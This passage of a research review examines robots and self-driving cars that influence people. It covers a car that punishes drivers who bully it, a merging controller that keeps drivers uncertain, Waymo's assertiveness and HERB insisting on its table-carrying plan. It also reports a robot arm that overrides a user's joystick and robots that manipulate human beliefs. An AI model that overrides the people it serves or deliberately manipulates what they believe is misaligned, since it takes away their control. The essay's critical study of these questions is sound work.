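Cooper, Lee and colleagues studied this with an online game in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). A player's car and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Players moved forwards or backwards with the arrow keys and earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to get across. Each person played 20 rounds. In half of them the player started closer to the bridge and had the right of way, and in the other half the self-driving car did.

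For the control group, the self-driving car waited whenever the player had the right of way. When the car had the right of way, it drove onto the bridge but backed off if the player entered too. The researchers called it bullying if a player forced the car back and finished first when the car had the right of way, or kept the car from crossing within the 26-second round.

Eight of the 55 players in the experiment, about 15%, never bullied the car. All 16 players in the control group who did bully it did so more than once. Players usually took a few rounds to discover that the car would back off, and then tended to push in at every opportunity, so they were learning rather than being bold from the start. One player called the car "completely submissive". Players also knew they were breaking a rule, since only 32% of the control group described their own driving as fair, while 91% described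 the car's as fair.

### Making it costly to push in

The other 37 players met a car that followed the right-of-way rules until someone bullied it, and then punished that player in the next round. The idea comes from the folk theorem, a result in game theory which shows that people who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. On a road, the threat has to be safe to carry out, so crashing into the other car is not an option. The researchers therefore capped what the player could earn and looked for the policy that was best for the car under that cap:

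π* = the π that maximises V_car(π, M(π)), provided that V_player(π, M(π)) ≤ θ

Here π is the car's policy, M(π) is the player's best response to it, V is what each side earns and θ is the cap. Without a cap, this is an ordinary Stackelberg game with the car as leader. The car's best policy is then to take the bridge first in every round, regardless of who has the right of way. With the cap at 2 cents, the car drives onto the bridge, blocks the player for 18 seconds and then finishes crossing.

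In the simplified game used for this calculation, a player earned about 12 cents for crossing first and 10 for crossing second. Forcing the car to give way gained her about 2 cents, but the slow round that followed cost her at least 8. If she behaved well in a round, the car went back to following the rules in the next.

Of the 31 players who bullied this car at least once, 14 never did so again, compared with none of the 16 in the control group (p = 0.0016). The other 17 did it again, but most players stopped after a few punishments. Players had fewer chances to bully the punishing car, because it took the bridge first in the slow rounds. But a player who pushed in at every chance would still have done so six or seven times in 20 rounds, instead of about ten, so a lack of opportunity can't explain why so many stopped after the first time.

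The car's horn may explain some of the effect. The car honked while a player was bullying it and throughout each slow round, and the researchers had noticed that without the horn, players did not understand why it behaved that way. They did not test the horn separately, but players' comments suggest that losing money mattered more. Although the car blocked people, 85% of the group described its driving as fair.

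This method would be hard to use in traffic, because a robotaxi would have to recognise the driver who had pushed in and meet her again soon afterwards. But if every car in a fleet runs the same program, a driver can learn as much from meeting 20 different robotaxis as from meeting one of them 20 times.

### Keeping drivers unsure

Mun and colleagues tried to prevent exploitation without punishing anyone. Their car, BAIT, started ahead of a driver in the next lane and had to merge in front of her. She could slow down to let it in, or keep going and block it.

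The program represents the driver's slowly changing belief about the car as a number, φ, from 0 (assertive) to 1 (defensive). It also tracks her driving strategy, the weight she currently gives to getting ahead and to avoiding a collision. In the model, the higher φ is, the more weight she tends to put on getting ahead.

The car can't observe the driver's strategy or her belief directly. It estimates her strategy from how she accelerates and steers. It estimates her belief from that strategy and from its own recent movements, since a driver it has just cut in on will probably expect it to do so again. It keeps 20 possible values of her belief, with 50 possible strategies for each, and gives more weight to those that fit what she does.

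The planner then compares 100 possible sequences of movements over the next five seconds. It rules out any that carry too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge, and scores the rest partly by the belief they would leave the driver with. Two formulas determine that part of the score:

influence cost = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²

trust cost = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

H is the entropy of the driver's belief, the same measure of uncertainty the unpredictable car used in the previous section. The planner minimises the cost. Calculating the formulas for three beliefs shows what each formula favours.

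| What the driver believes | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| The car will probably push in (φ = 0.1) | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| It could do either (φ = 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| The car will probably yield (φ = 0.9) | 0.39 | 0.20 |

A car that minimises the influence cost tries to keep the driver uncertain, while one that minimises the trust cost tries to be predictable and, less strongly, to look accommodating.

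The researchers tested a controller for each cost, plus a third that switched between the two costs from one merge to the next. The switching controller used the influence cost if fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded, or if the driver's estimated belief had risen above 0.7. Otherwise, it used the trust cost.

Thirty people drove 20 consecutive merges against each of three controllers in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They got furthest along the lane against the trust controller, and gained more ground as the merges went on. This gain probably came from learning that the car would let them through, rather than from better steering, because the other two controllers kept the same people back throughout. The switching controller held drivers back about as well as the influence controller.

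After driving against each controller, people rated it on a seven-point scale. The table gives the medians.

| | Trust controller | Influence controller | Switching controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Felt comfortable | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Could anticipate the car | 6 | not reported | 4 |

Mun and colleagues present the switching controller as a way to keep influence while losing less trust. People trusted it significantly more than the influence controller, but its median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale, and people felt just as tense with it. It is also unclear whether people disliked the influence controller because it was less predictable than the trust controller or because it got in front of them more often.

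The researchers also ran the switching controller on a small electric vehicle, which merged ten times in front of a car with a human driver, who consistently yielded. This shows that the program can run fast enough in a real vehicle, but without another controller for comparison, it doesn't show that switching made the driver yield.

### Whether predictability is the problem

Mun and colleagues go further and conclude that "predictability, not belief direction, governs influence". If they are right, drivers would be as ready to exploit a car that always pushes in as one that always yields. That would be surprising, because a driver's best response to a car that always pushes in is usually to yield.

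The evidence is a simulation with a variant of the trust controller designed to be predictable and to look assertive. Simulated drivers made about 1,963 units of progress along the lane against this variant, almost the same as the 1,958 they made against the trust controller. They made only 1,534 against the unpredictable influence controller.

The rules for the simulated driver made this result likely. The driver became cautious when the entropy of its belief was above 0.75, and switched to aggressive driving when the entropy stayed below 0.70 for six steps. But entropy measures only how certain the driver is, so it falls below 0.70 both when φ is above about 0.81 (the driver expects the car to yield) and when φ is below about 0.19 (the driver expects the car to push in). A simulated driver convinced that the car would never give way therefore drove aggressively at it, which few real drivers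 would do.

The researchers based this rule on the finding that a predictable car's influence fades. But the drone in those earlier experiments backed down when people insisted, and the car may have too. People who take advantage of a robot that backs down might well yield to one that never does.

The variant may not have been very assertive either. If it used the same weights as the trust controller, its cost was 0.28 when the driver was fairly sure it would yield and 0.20 when she was fairly sure it would push in. The difference is small, and to change her mind the car would first have to make her unsure, when its cost would be about 0.93. Suppose her belief is 0.9 and each new observation counts for a quarter of it. Over the next five seconds, trying to look assertive would then have a total cost of about 3.7, compared with about 1.4 for leaving her belief alone. A planner that looks only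 five seconds ahead therefore has little reason to change a defensive reputation, which could be why the two cars got such similar results.

None of the 30 people in the study drove against the predictably assertive variant. Other experiments with people suggest that a robot can be predictable and still influence them. Bullying the punishing car on the bridge always led to a slow round, and nearly half of those who bullied it stopped after the first time. People also seem to have learned to wait for the assertive arm in the pick-and-place pilot.

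There is also some evidence about drivers who meet a car that never yields. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), 50 New Yorkers drove through 12 intersections in virtual reality. At each one, a self-driving car arrived at about the same time as they did. One version of the car always slowed down and another never did. To decide whether to go, a third, adaptive version imitated how human drivers had responded to one another. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the same experiment to show who crossed first.

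| | Trials in which the car crossed first |
|---|---|
| Never yields | 185 of 195 |
| Adapts to the driver | 84 of 200 |
| Always yields | 48 of 199 |

Even when the participant clearly had the right of way, the car that never yielded crossed first in 70 of 74 trials. People evidently give way to a car that just drives on. But all the cars looked the same and came in random order, so participants couldn't learn what a particular car would do. The experiment doesn't show whether people would keep yielding after meeting the same car many times.

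The car that always yielded still crossed first in about a quarter of its trials. It approached the intersection at a slow, constant speed, and people hesitated significantly more than with either of the other cars. Several could not tell whether it was going to stop. One said, "I just waited there until they eventually went." A driver can take advantage of a defensive car only if she knows it will yield, and if she can't tell, both may end up waiting.

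The car that never yielded caused the most stress, and 20 people described it as aggressive. A few found it easy to deal with because it was so clear what it would do. The adaptive car was the least stressful and the most familiar.

Getting people to yield may also make the road more dangerous. In another simulator study, *Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that drivers were more likely to exploit conservative automated cars. Aggressive cars made drivers more passive, but the drivers' manoeuvres were riskier and left less time before they would have collided.

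A fourth controller in the merging experiment would test the claim about predictability directly. In each of the 20 meetings, the car would signal early and complete the merge unless a crash was imminent. If drivers stopped yielding to it, predictability would be the problem. If they kept yielding, the problem with the trust controller would be that it gives way, and a car would not need to confuse people to merge.

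### Robotaxis on public roads

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has made its cars more assertive. In June 2025, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* described Waymos in San Francisco starting to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had almost cleared the road. Later that year Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars which are too passive disrupt traffic (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*).

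Waymo has also said that assertiveness helps its cars blend in and makes them more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. The reason is presumably that people are used to drivers who take their turn. Mun and colleagues, by contrast, expect a car to gain influence by being harder to predict. The New York experiment gives Waymo's view some support, since people found the car that imitated human drivers the most familiar.

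Some drivers do take advantage of Waymo's cars, although Waymo does not say in these reports that it was responding to them. In a video described in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, Riley Rojas, a driver in Texas, says that she goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. One of the New York participants recalled that they and a Waymo would both stop at intersections in San Francisco for up to 30 seconds, and that the participant usually ended up going first.

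Pedestrians can also take advantage of a car that always gives way. The Changing Lanes commentary *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argues that the danger of being hit has always discouraged people from stepping out in front of cars, and that a car that always brakes removes this deterrent. Passengers and the drivers behind them then lose out. The commentary considers fines based on the cars' own cameras, and separate lanes for robotaxis, but favours social disapproval, which a loud alarm or an operator speaking through a loudspeaker could reinforce. The horn in the bridge game worked similarly, but it also came with a loss of money.

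Drivers typically leave a smaller gap when they cut in front of a Waymo than when they cut in front of an ordinary car, according to *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026). In nearly 26,000 short recordings that Waymo's cars had made on public roads, the researchers found 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo, with a median gap of 7.58 metres, and 3,172 in front of an ordinary car nearby, with a median gap of 9.57 metres. Most of the difference remained when they compared only cars travelling at similar speeds, with medians of 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

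Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers may deliberately exploit a car that won't speed up to shut them out. Others may just have noticed that Waymos brake smoothly and reliably, which makes a smaller gap reasonably safe. Gaps under 5 metres, the most extreme manoeuvres, made up 9.1% of those in front of Waymos and 14.4% of those in front of ordinary cars, which gives little support to the idea that bullying is widespread.

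Drivers who cut in on a Waymo were also typically going 6.9 kilometres per hour faster than it, compared with 3.8 for those who cut in on ordinary cars. The researchers treat this as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to accommodate them. But a driver who cuts in at a higher speed is pulling away, and so needs less room. Waymos also leave more space ahead of them than most people do, which may attract drivers who would not otherwise have changed lanes. Each recording lasts about nine seconds, so the data can't show whether drivers took smaller gaps as they got to know the cars.

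Earlier field studies disagree about the cause as well. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes a Dutch experiment with a car that only appeared to drive itself. The experiment found that people could exploit automated cars by merging abruptly in front of them. The paper also cites researchers who doubt this and argue that drivers respond to how much they trust the technology rather than to how the car drives. If these researchers are right, people might keep cutting in even after a company made its cars more assertive, until the cars' reputation changed.

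Reactions to the more assertive Waymos have been mixed. Bindley spoke to a regular passenger in San Francisco who used to avoid taking them downtown because they got stuck behind parked vehicles. The passenger now thinks they manage as well as an Uber driver. A pedestrian was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it, and a driver who saw two of them changing lanes in a tunnel compared them to aggressive New York taxis. Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. But that figure covers 100 million miles in five cities, including the years when the cars were more cautious, so it doesn't measure how the change affected safety.

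California has since barred Waymo from its freeways, effective 11 November 2026. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited cars that had driven into closed construction zones and a Waymo that had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing the traffic. The state did not ban the cars for pushing in on other drivers.

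These accounts describe how people feel about the change, but not whether they have stopped taking advantage of the cars. Alhuraish and colleagues used recordings from a 2021 dataset, which was released well before Waymo's cars became more assertive. Repeating the comparison with recent recordings from the same cities would show whether drivers now leave a Waymo as much room as they leave other cars.

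## Robots that insist on their own plan for the team's benefit

A robotaxi that pushes in saves time by delaying another driver. Two partners carrying a table out of a room have no such conflict, since they can't get it out unless both turn it the same way. But they may disagree about which way to turn it, and one may know something the other doesn't.

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, studied this with HERB, the robot that stamped boxes in the gift-wrapping experiment. HERB can leave the room either facing the door or with its back to it. Facing the door is better because it gives HERB's forward-facing sensor a clear view of the exit, but a person who doesn't know this may prefer the other way. The researchers wanted HERB to insist on the better plan with people who would eventually accept it, and otherwise to give way.

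### Estimating whether a person will switch

Their model describes a person's willingness to change plans with a single number, α, which they call adaptability. If the person and the robot try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move. On the next turn, she switches to the robot's plan with probability α and otherwise keeps her own. They also assume a bounded memory, meaning that she judges what the robot is trying to do from only the most recent turns, in this case the last three.

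The robot can't observe α, so it starts by giving equal probability to five possible values. It learns nothing from the first disagreement, because she isn't yet responding to an earlier one. After that, each time she insists, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If she switches, it multiplies by α instead.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Chance she switches next |
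|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first clash | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| She then insists once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| She insists again | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 17% |
| She switches straight away instead | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 75% |

Whether the robot should keep insisting depends on how much better its plan is. In a follow-up study, the researchers set the reward at 20 for the better plan and 15 for the worse one, and reduced it by 10% for each turn of delay. Suppose, for simplicity, that the job is finished after one turn in which they agree, and that the robot can get that agreement immediately by joining her plan. Giving in now earns 15. Insisting once more earns 20 if she switches, and 13.5 if she doesn't and the robot gives in on the next turn. Insisting is worthwhile if the chance of her switching is above 1.5/6.5, or about 23%. The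 robot therefore insists at 50% and at 25%, and gives in at 17%, after three clashes. The real task takes several turns, so the full calculation is longer. In the researchers' simulation of someone who never switches, the robot gave in after two turns.

How well the robot judges a person's adaptability depends on how many turns it remembers. In a pilot with 30 people, the researchers used a memory of one turn. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot switched plans at the same time and clashed again. When the person then returned to her original plan, it matched what the robot had done one turn earlier, so the robot wrongly judged her adaptable and kept insisting on its plan while she insisted on hers. With a memory of three turns, the robot could detect that she had gone back to her own plan.

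### Who adapted, and which robot they trusted

The main experiment was online, and people pressed buttons to turn the table. If the robot chose the same direction, they saw a video of the table turning. If not, they saw a message saying that they and the robot had tried to turn it in different directions. The researchers steered people towards the worse plan by telling them that the table was already turned slightly that way, and excluded anyone who preferred the robot's plan from the start. The remaining 69 people each worked with one of three robots.

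The fixed robot always turned the table towards the better position. The mutually adaptive robot used the model. The third robot learned the person's preference through cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles so that she can show it what she wants.

By the last round, 57% of people who worked with the mutually adaptive robot had switched to the robot's plan, compared with 26% of those who had cross-trained (p = 0.036). Everyone who worked with the fixed robot adopted its plan, because there was no other way to finish.

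People rated the mutually adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one (p = 0.048), but they were no more satisfied with the teamwork. The trust result is borderline and comes from a short task with no real table to carry. People who were slower to switch with the fixed robot tended to trust it less, though this trend was not significant. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, quotes a participant who called the fixed robot "stubborn" and complained that it blocked the direction that would have been the least work for them.

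### Learning that the robot gives in

When a robot gives in to stubborn people, they also learn that it will give in. In a second experiment, 43 people did the table task in two parts, with the robot's estimate of α reset between them. The share who followed the robot's plan was 47% in the first part and 53% in the second, which is not a significant change. Everyone who adopted the plan in the first part kept to it in the second, but only 13% of the others switched to it. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to be more willing to adapt if they trusted the robot more. The people who had held out did trust the robot more after it gave in, but they had also become more confident that their own way worked.

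Another 58 people carried the table and then met HERB in a hallway, where the two had to pass on opposite sides. Of those who had kept to their own plan with the table, 79% did so again in the hallway. One explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Some of this consistency may reflect temperament, but comments like this suggest people had learned from the robot's behaviour, much as players in the bridge game learned that the self-driving car would back off.

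The people who had adopted the robot's plan for the table split evenly in the hallway. They had never seen how the robot responded when someone held out, so, like the person at the workbench who always waits, they couldn't discover that it would have given way.

### Telling people what to do

HERB had not spoken in the earlier experiments. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) let it speak during the same task, and recruited 151 people online. When the robot was silent, 60% adapted. When it could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% did, which was not significantly more. When it could ask people to turn the table clockwise, everyone adapted. The robot would still have given in to anyone who kept ignoring both its movements and its words, but nobody did.

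People trusted the robot that gave commands about as much as the silent one, but the researchers could not show this for the robot that claimed to know best. One person remarked that "he thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up, the researchers removed the words "I think" from the robot's claim, but people were still sceptical.

A command at least tells people what to do next, while a claim to know best gives them nothing to act on or check. Neither version of the robot gave the actual reason for its plan, although one participant guessed that it was to see the doorway. An explanation about the sensor might have persuaded people without ordering them about or asking for blind trust.

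### Learning only what the robot has shown

Sometimes a person needs to do something different to make the robot's plan work, rather than adopt the plan themselves. In the table-clearing study mentioned at the start, Nikolaidis and colleagues had 60 people put cups in a bin while a robot arm collected two bottles. The arm had two limitations that the participants didn't know about. It couldn't detect one of the bins, so it might knock the cups off the table as it reached for a bottle, and it couldn't lift the farther bottle if that was full of water. The table shows how many objects ended up in the bins.

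| | Person clears cups | Also moves a bin | Also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot takes the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot tries to take both | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The researchers assumed that people start by just clearing the cups and have a 90% chance of learning the best response to an action each time they see it go wrong. This adaptation is partial because seeing the cups fall teaches people to move a bin but not to empty the bottle.

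A robot that tries for both bottles in every round can expect 0 points in the first round, 3.6 in the second and 3.96 in the third, for a total of 7.56. It fails on purpose in the first round to show people what it can't do. A robot that assumes people learn everything from any failure would start with the nearer bottle, which gives up fewer points, and then go for both. It would expect a total of 8.56. But if people learn only from what they have seen, it can expect 1, 0 and 3.6 points, for a total of 4.6.

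In the experiment, the robot that planned for partial adaptation earned 42% more than the other when it had to infer whether people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked them and told the robot. The model's figures imply a gain of 64%, but people's behaviour differed somewhat from the model's assumptions. With the robot that started with the nearer bottle, four out of ten people emptied the other bottle in the second round without having seen the robot fail to lift it. After one failure with both bottles, 73% had learned what to do, compared with the 90% assumed in the model. Everyone had learned by the third round, but the experimenter had helped by telling them when the arm exceeded its limits and explaining roughly what that meant.

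Failing on purpose is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain to use what is learned from it. With two rounds, trying for both bottles would earn 3.6 points on average, less than the 4 points from doing nothing. This fits Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey's finding that in longer interactions, robots do better to reveal what they can do.

### When the person can't block the robot

A person carrying a table with a robot can block the robot's plan, but someone steering a robot arm with a joystick can't if the arm's program is able to override her. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, point out that a robot rewarded only for the task would then ignore her. They therefore penalised disagreement. The robot earned 11 points for reaching the better of two bottles and 10 for reaching the other, but it lost up to 0.32 points for each step it spent heading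 for a different bottle from the person's. Over four such steps it could lose 1.28 points, more than the one extra point it would earn from the better bottle. The robot would therefore switch to the person's bottle if it predicted a long disagreement.

In one study, 51 people each said which bottle they would pick up first, and the experimenters set the other bottle as the better choice. Each person did three trials. With the mutually adaptive robot, nine of 16 people ended the last trial with the robot's choice, and 12 did so in at least one trial. With a robot that always followed the person's preference, 15 of 17 people kept to their own choice in all three trials.

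The fixed robot scored highest because it ignored the joystick and always went to the better bottle. But people trusted it less than the mutually adaptive robot (p = 0.010) and thought it collaborated less well. They did not trust the mutually adaptive robot significantly less than the one that always complied. The researchers had warned people in the mutually adaptive and always-compliant groups that the robot had a mind of its own and might not follow their inputs. They don't mention warning the group with the fixed robot, so surprise may explain some of its lower rating.

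The robot doesn't always give in to a stubborn person. Some simulated people who never switched began by moving straight ahead, which didn't reveal which bottle they wanted. By the time the robot had inferred that they were stubborn, it was so close to its own choice that it carried on.

### A plan that people couldn't learn

Everyone who worked with the fixed HERB found the right response, but they had only two directions to choose from and got a message after every clash. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) describes a harder case, a computer game in which a person and a robot had to repair two broken devices. The person first had to fetch a component from a toolbox. Then both had to stand at the same device and repair it at the same time. They had 30 steps to fix everything, including a third device that the robot could maintain alone.

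One robot's plan allowed only for a partner who made almost no mistakes. Ten people each played eight rounds with it. Three never succeeded, three succeeded once, and four succeeded two or three times, for an overall success rate of 16%. The same people succeeded in 81% and 75% of rounds with two other robots, whose plans allowed for a wider range of human behaviour.

People often made the mistake of arriving at a device without a component. They then had to go back to the toolbox, which the first robot's plan didn't cover, so the robot got stuck repeating itself. It did respond to partners who followed its plan, so its behaviour wasn't completely fixed. But once it was stuck, the person often had no way to get it moving again. Six of the ten felt that neither side had adapted, and nobody preferred this robot.

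The occasional successes show that a workable response existed, at least for someone who made no early mistakes, but people couldn't find it reliably in eight rounds. A robot can train people by holding to its plan only if they can tell what it is waiting for and are able to do it.

### What separates this from self-serving influence

A robot counts as influencing people if it changes what they do and scores better as a result, whether it carries a table or cuts in front of a driver. The most obvious difference is in who gains. The merging car of Mun and colleagues benefits when the driver gives up the lane, while HERB benefits only when the table leaves the room, which is also the person's goal. But even partners with a shared goal may not share the work equally. HERB's reward depended on which way round the table ended up and how soon, not on the person's effort, so if the complaint about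 extra work was accurate, the better plan for the team was worse for that person.

The robot's plan must also really be better than the person's. In these experiments it was better only because the researchers defined it that way. In the joystick task, the better bottle was whichever one the person hadn't chosen. In the hallway, HERB was set to take whichever side the person had picked, and in a separate test with 65 people, 48% still moved over for it. People evidently follow an insistent robot without knowing whether its plan is any better. The model also doesn't allow for the person knowing something the robot doesn't. If she refuses to turn the table because there is a step behind her, the robot lowers its estimate of her adaptability but not its rating of its own plan.

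Her ability to refuse is therefore important. A robot that eventually gives in does less harm when it is wrong, even if it mistakes her knowledge for stubbornness. Refusal lasts longer in a newer model of a person and a robot carrying things together. In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025) model stubbornness as growing while the robot leads a person along a path she doesn't want. Once it passes a threshold, she takes the lead and keeps it until the job is done. They used feedback from 20 people to develop the method, but tested its performance in simulation.

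People who adopted HERB's plan at once never saw it give in, so they didn't know they could refuse, and the right to do so was of little use to them. The researchers could have told half the participants beforehand that HERB would follow them if they insisted. If far fewer people had adapted in that half, those who weren't told were probably complying because they saw no alternative.

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked people about household robots with four levels of autonomy. People more strongly preferred robots that put the user's control first when the job was risky, such as making a snack for a child with allergies. But a robot would have an unusually good reason to insist on its own plan if it had a record of an allergy the user had forgotten. People might still feel in control if they could decide in advance when the robot may overrule them,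 since participants felt in control of a robot that acted on its own if they had programmed it themselves.

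## Delivery robots on pavements and mobile robots at work

Someone who owns a household robot can decide in advance when it may overrule her, but a pedestrian can't do this with a delivery robot on the pavement, and a warehouse worker may have to share an aisle with robots that her employer chose. Pedestrians and workers may meet the same kind of robot day after day, which gives them far more chance to learn how it behaves than anyone had in the laboratory.

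### Following robots through the streets

Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025), in *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied how people in two English towns, Milton Keynes and Northampton, dealt with the small wheeled robots that Starship Technologies uses to deliver food. On three days between August 2022 and March 2023, two of the researchers followed robots and recorded about six hours of video. They either waited where the robots park and followed one as it set off, or ordered food themselves to film the whole journey. One used a wide-angle camera and the other a phone, and they synchronised the two recordings.

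Their approach, ethnomethodology, examines how people make sense of everyday situations and make their own actions understandable to others. The researchers described short episodes movement by movement, without counting or timing encounters, and used each movement to infer what the person expected. For example, someone who steps towards the kerb well before a robot arrives evidently expects it to keep coming. Because the researchers chose the clearest episodes, the episodes can't show how often people yield.

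They describe six in detail. In one, a person followed a robot at a steady distance for about 12 seconds. The robot then slowed, drifted across the pavement and braked so hard that its rear wheels left the ground. The person stopped abruptly, swung out an arm for balance and began to step round the robot on the left. The robot set off again, and the person overtook it on the right.

On a wide pavement, a robot drove straight at three people walking together. The group spread into an arc around it, although by custom a lone walker goes round a group. On a narrower pavement, two people moved into single file before a robot reached them, then squeezed past a post along the edge of the kerb. Someone else walked straight at a robot and swung round it at the last moment, almost touching it. The robot turned aside only after the person had gone.

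At the entrance to a shopping centre, a robot braked for a person who walked quickly across its path. A second person, who had stopped to let the robot pass, apparently thought it had braked to let them go first. The robot soon drove on towards the second person, who had to hurry out of its way.

The robot responded to people by braking in five of the six episodes. Braking prevents a collision, but the robot still takes up part of the pavement and the person has to find a way past. People changed their speed, their side of the pavement and their formation, often before the robot had done anything. Reeves and colleagues call this accommodation and think "collaboration" is a misleading word for it, because only the people were working out what the other would do.

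### One encounter, step by step

In the remaining episode, a robot and a person pushing a buggy approached each other along a row of shops, and the researchers do not mention any braking.

| | Robot | Person with the buggy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers round a bin with rubbish bags piled against it, towards the middle of the pavement | Moves over towards the shop fronts |
| 2 | Clears the bin but keeps moving towards the shops | Pulls in even closer, then stops |
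| 3 | Straightens and drives on | Waits |
| 4 | Steers slightly away and passes | Blows out their cheeks, then sets off once the way is clear |

The person made room early, which would normally have been enough for two walkers to pass, but the robot then used up that room. By the second step, one of them had to stop. Most people would expect the buggy to go first, and the person's exasperated expression suggests that they did too.

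If the person had kept going, the robot would probably have braked, as it did in the other episodes. But a stationary robot in the middle of the pavement is harder to get round with a buggy, so stopping may still have been the person's best response.

These recordings show people accommodating the robots, but researchers would have to follow the same people over time to show that they had learned to. The robots had been operating in Milton Keynes for about four years and in Northampton for about two, so many of the people filmed had probably met them before. Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell first encounters from later ones. The pair who formed a line early may have learned to do so from earlier encounters, or they may do the same for anything wide that comes towards them. The person who swerved round the robot at the last moment may have learned that it would brake,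 or may just have been in a hurry.

A study could recruit people who walk along the same street every day, start filming them before a robot delivery service starts and continue for several months. They would be learning to yield if they moved aside earlier and further as the months passed, and learning to take advantage of the robots if they increasingly walked straight at them and relied on them to brake.

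### Sharing an aisle with Amazon's robots

Warehouse workers would be easier to follow over time, because the same people and robots share a building for months. Fraune and Knepper's *But Where Are You Going?!* brings together five small studies of Amazon workers and robots that move carts of goods. The people do the same job in the same space.

For one study, a researcher worked a shift moving carts, with no robots present. Many of the walkways were only 1.2 to 1.8 metres wide, and the carts nearly filled them. Workers had settled rules for passing, and whoever could move most easily gave way. Someone with empty hands made room for someone with a load, and someone with a loaded pallet truck made room for a cart, which is harder to steer. Workers also knew where others were likely to be going, because empty pallet trucks headed for the middle of the building and full ones for the loading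 doors. Some workers turned back to avoid passing others.

Workers wanted similar information about the robots: where a robot was going, whether it would turn away before it reached them, and whether it had noticed them. One suggested a sign on the robot's back showing its destination. Others wanted robots to keep to one side of an aisle, so that people could see at once which side was free, and to slow down or stop at blind corners. In the focus groups, 24 workers also wanted robots to give priority to whoever had the heaviest load, the most restricted view or the least mobility, much as people already did for one another.

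Without this information, workers drew sometimes unjustified conclusions from how a robot moved. When one robot stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, a worker decided that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person, without knowing whether it could detect people at all. Someone who drew this conclusion from a few such stops might take more risks around the robot than its sensors made safe.

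In another study, 20 workers and managers acted out encounters, with some playing the robots. Most assumed at first that a robot would be too simple to take account of them, and said they would be content to adjust to it as long as it moved predictably. When the researchers then suggested that robots might become more capable, participants asked for the right of way, about 6 feet of space, and robots that would move out of a narrow passage to let them through first. Their earlier willingness to yield therefore reflected their beliefs about what robots could do more than how they wanted to work.

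Workers also wanted consistency, and some said a robot should not behave differently when a person was in a hurry. This could conflict with giving people priority according to their needs, but a simple rule such as "always give way to a loaded cart" might satisfy both requests.

The studies mostly report what workers said they would do. They don't measure how far people moved aside or how much time they lost. Some participants had worked near the newest robot, Proteus, for two weeks and others for up to eight months. The paper doesn't compare these groups, so it can't show whether people yielded more with experience.

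Amazon also has an interest in the answers. Fraune and Knepper did the research for the company, which needs its robots to meet delivery deadlines. They explain that its engineers weigh workers' comfort against other priorities such as reliability. Workers took part during paid hours. The researchers promised them anonymity and told them they could leave at any time, but some may still have been reluctant to criticise robots their employer had decided to use.

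Fraune and Knepper recommend that robots give people priority where possible. They also recommend training workers in how to behave around the robots until the robots move better. Training could prevent accidents, but it also makes adjusting to the robots part of the worker's job. Amazon could measure that adjustment by comparing how much room the same workers give the robots in their first week and six months later.

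### Who takes the lift first

Training changes what people expect before they meet a robot. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) tried to do this with two sentences of text. In an online experiment, they asked 335 people to imagine waiting for a lift in a high-rise building, in a hurry and carrying heavy shopping. A humanoid robot delivering food also needed the lift, which had room for only one of them.

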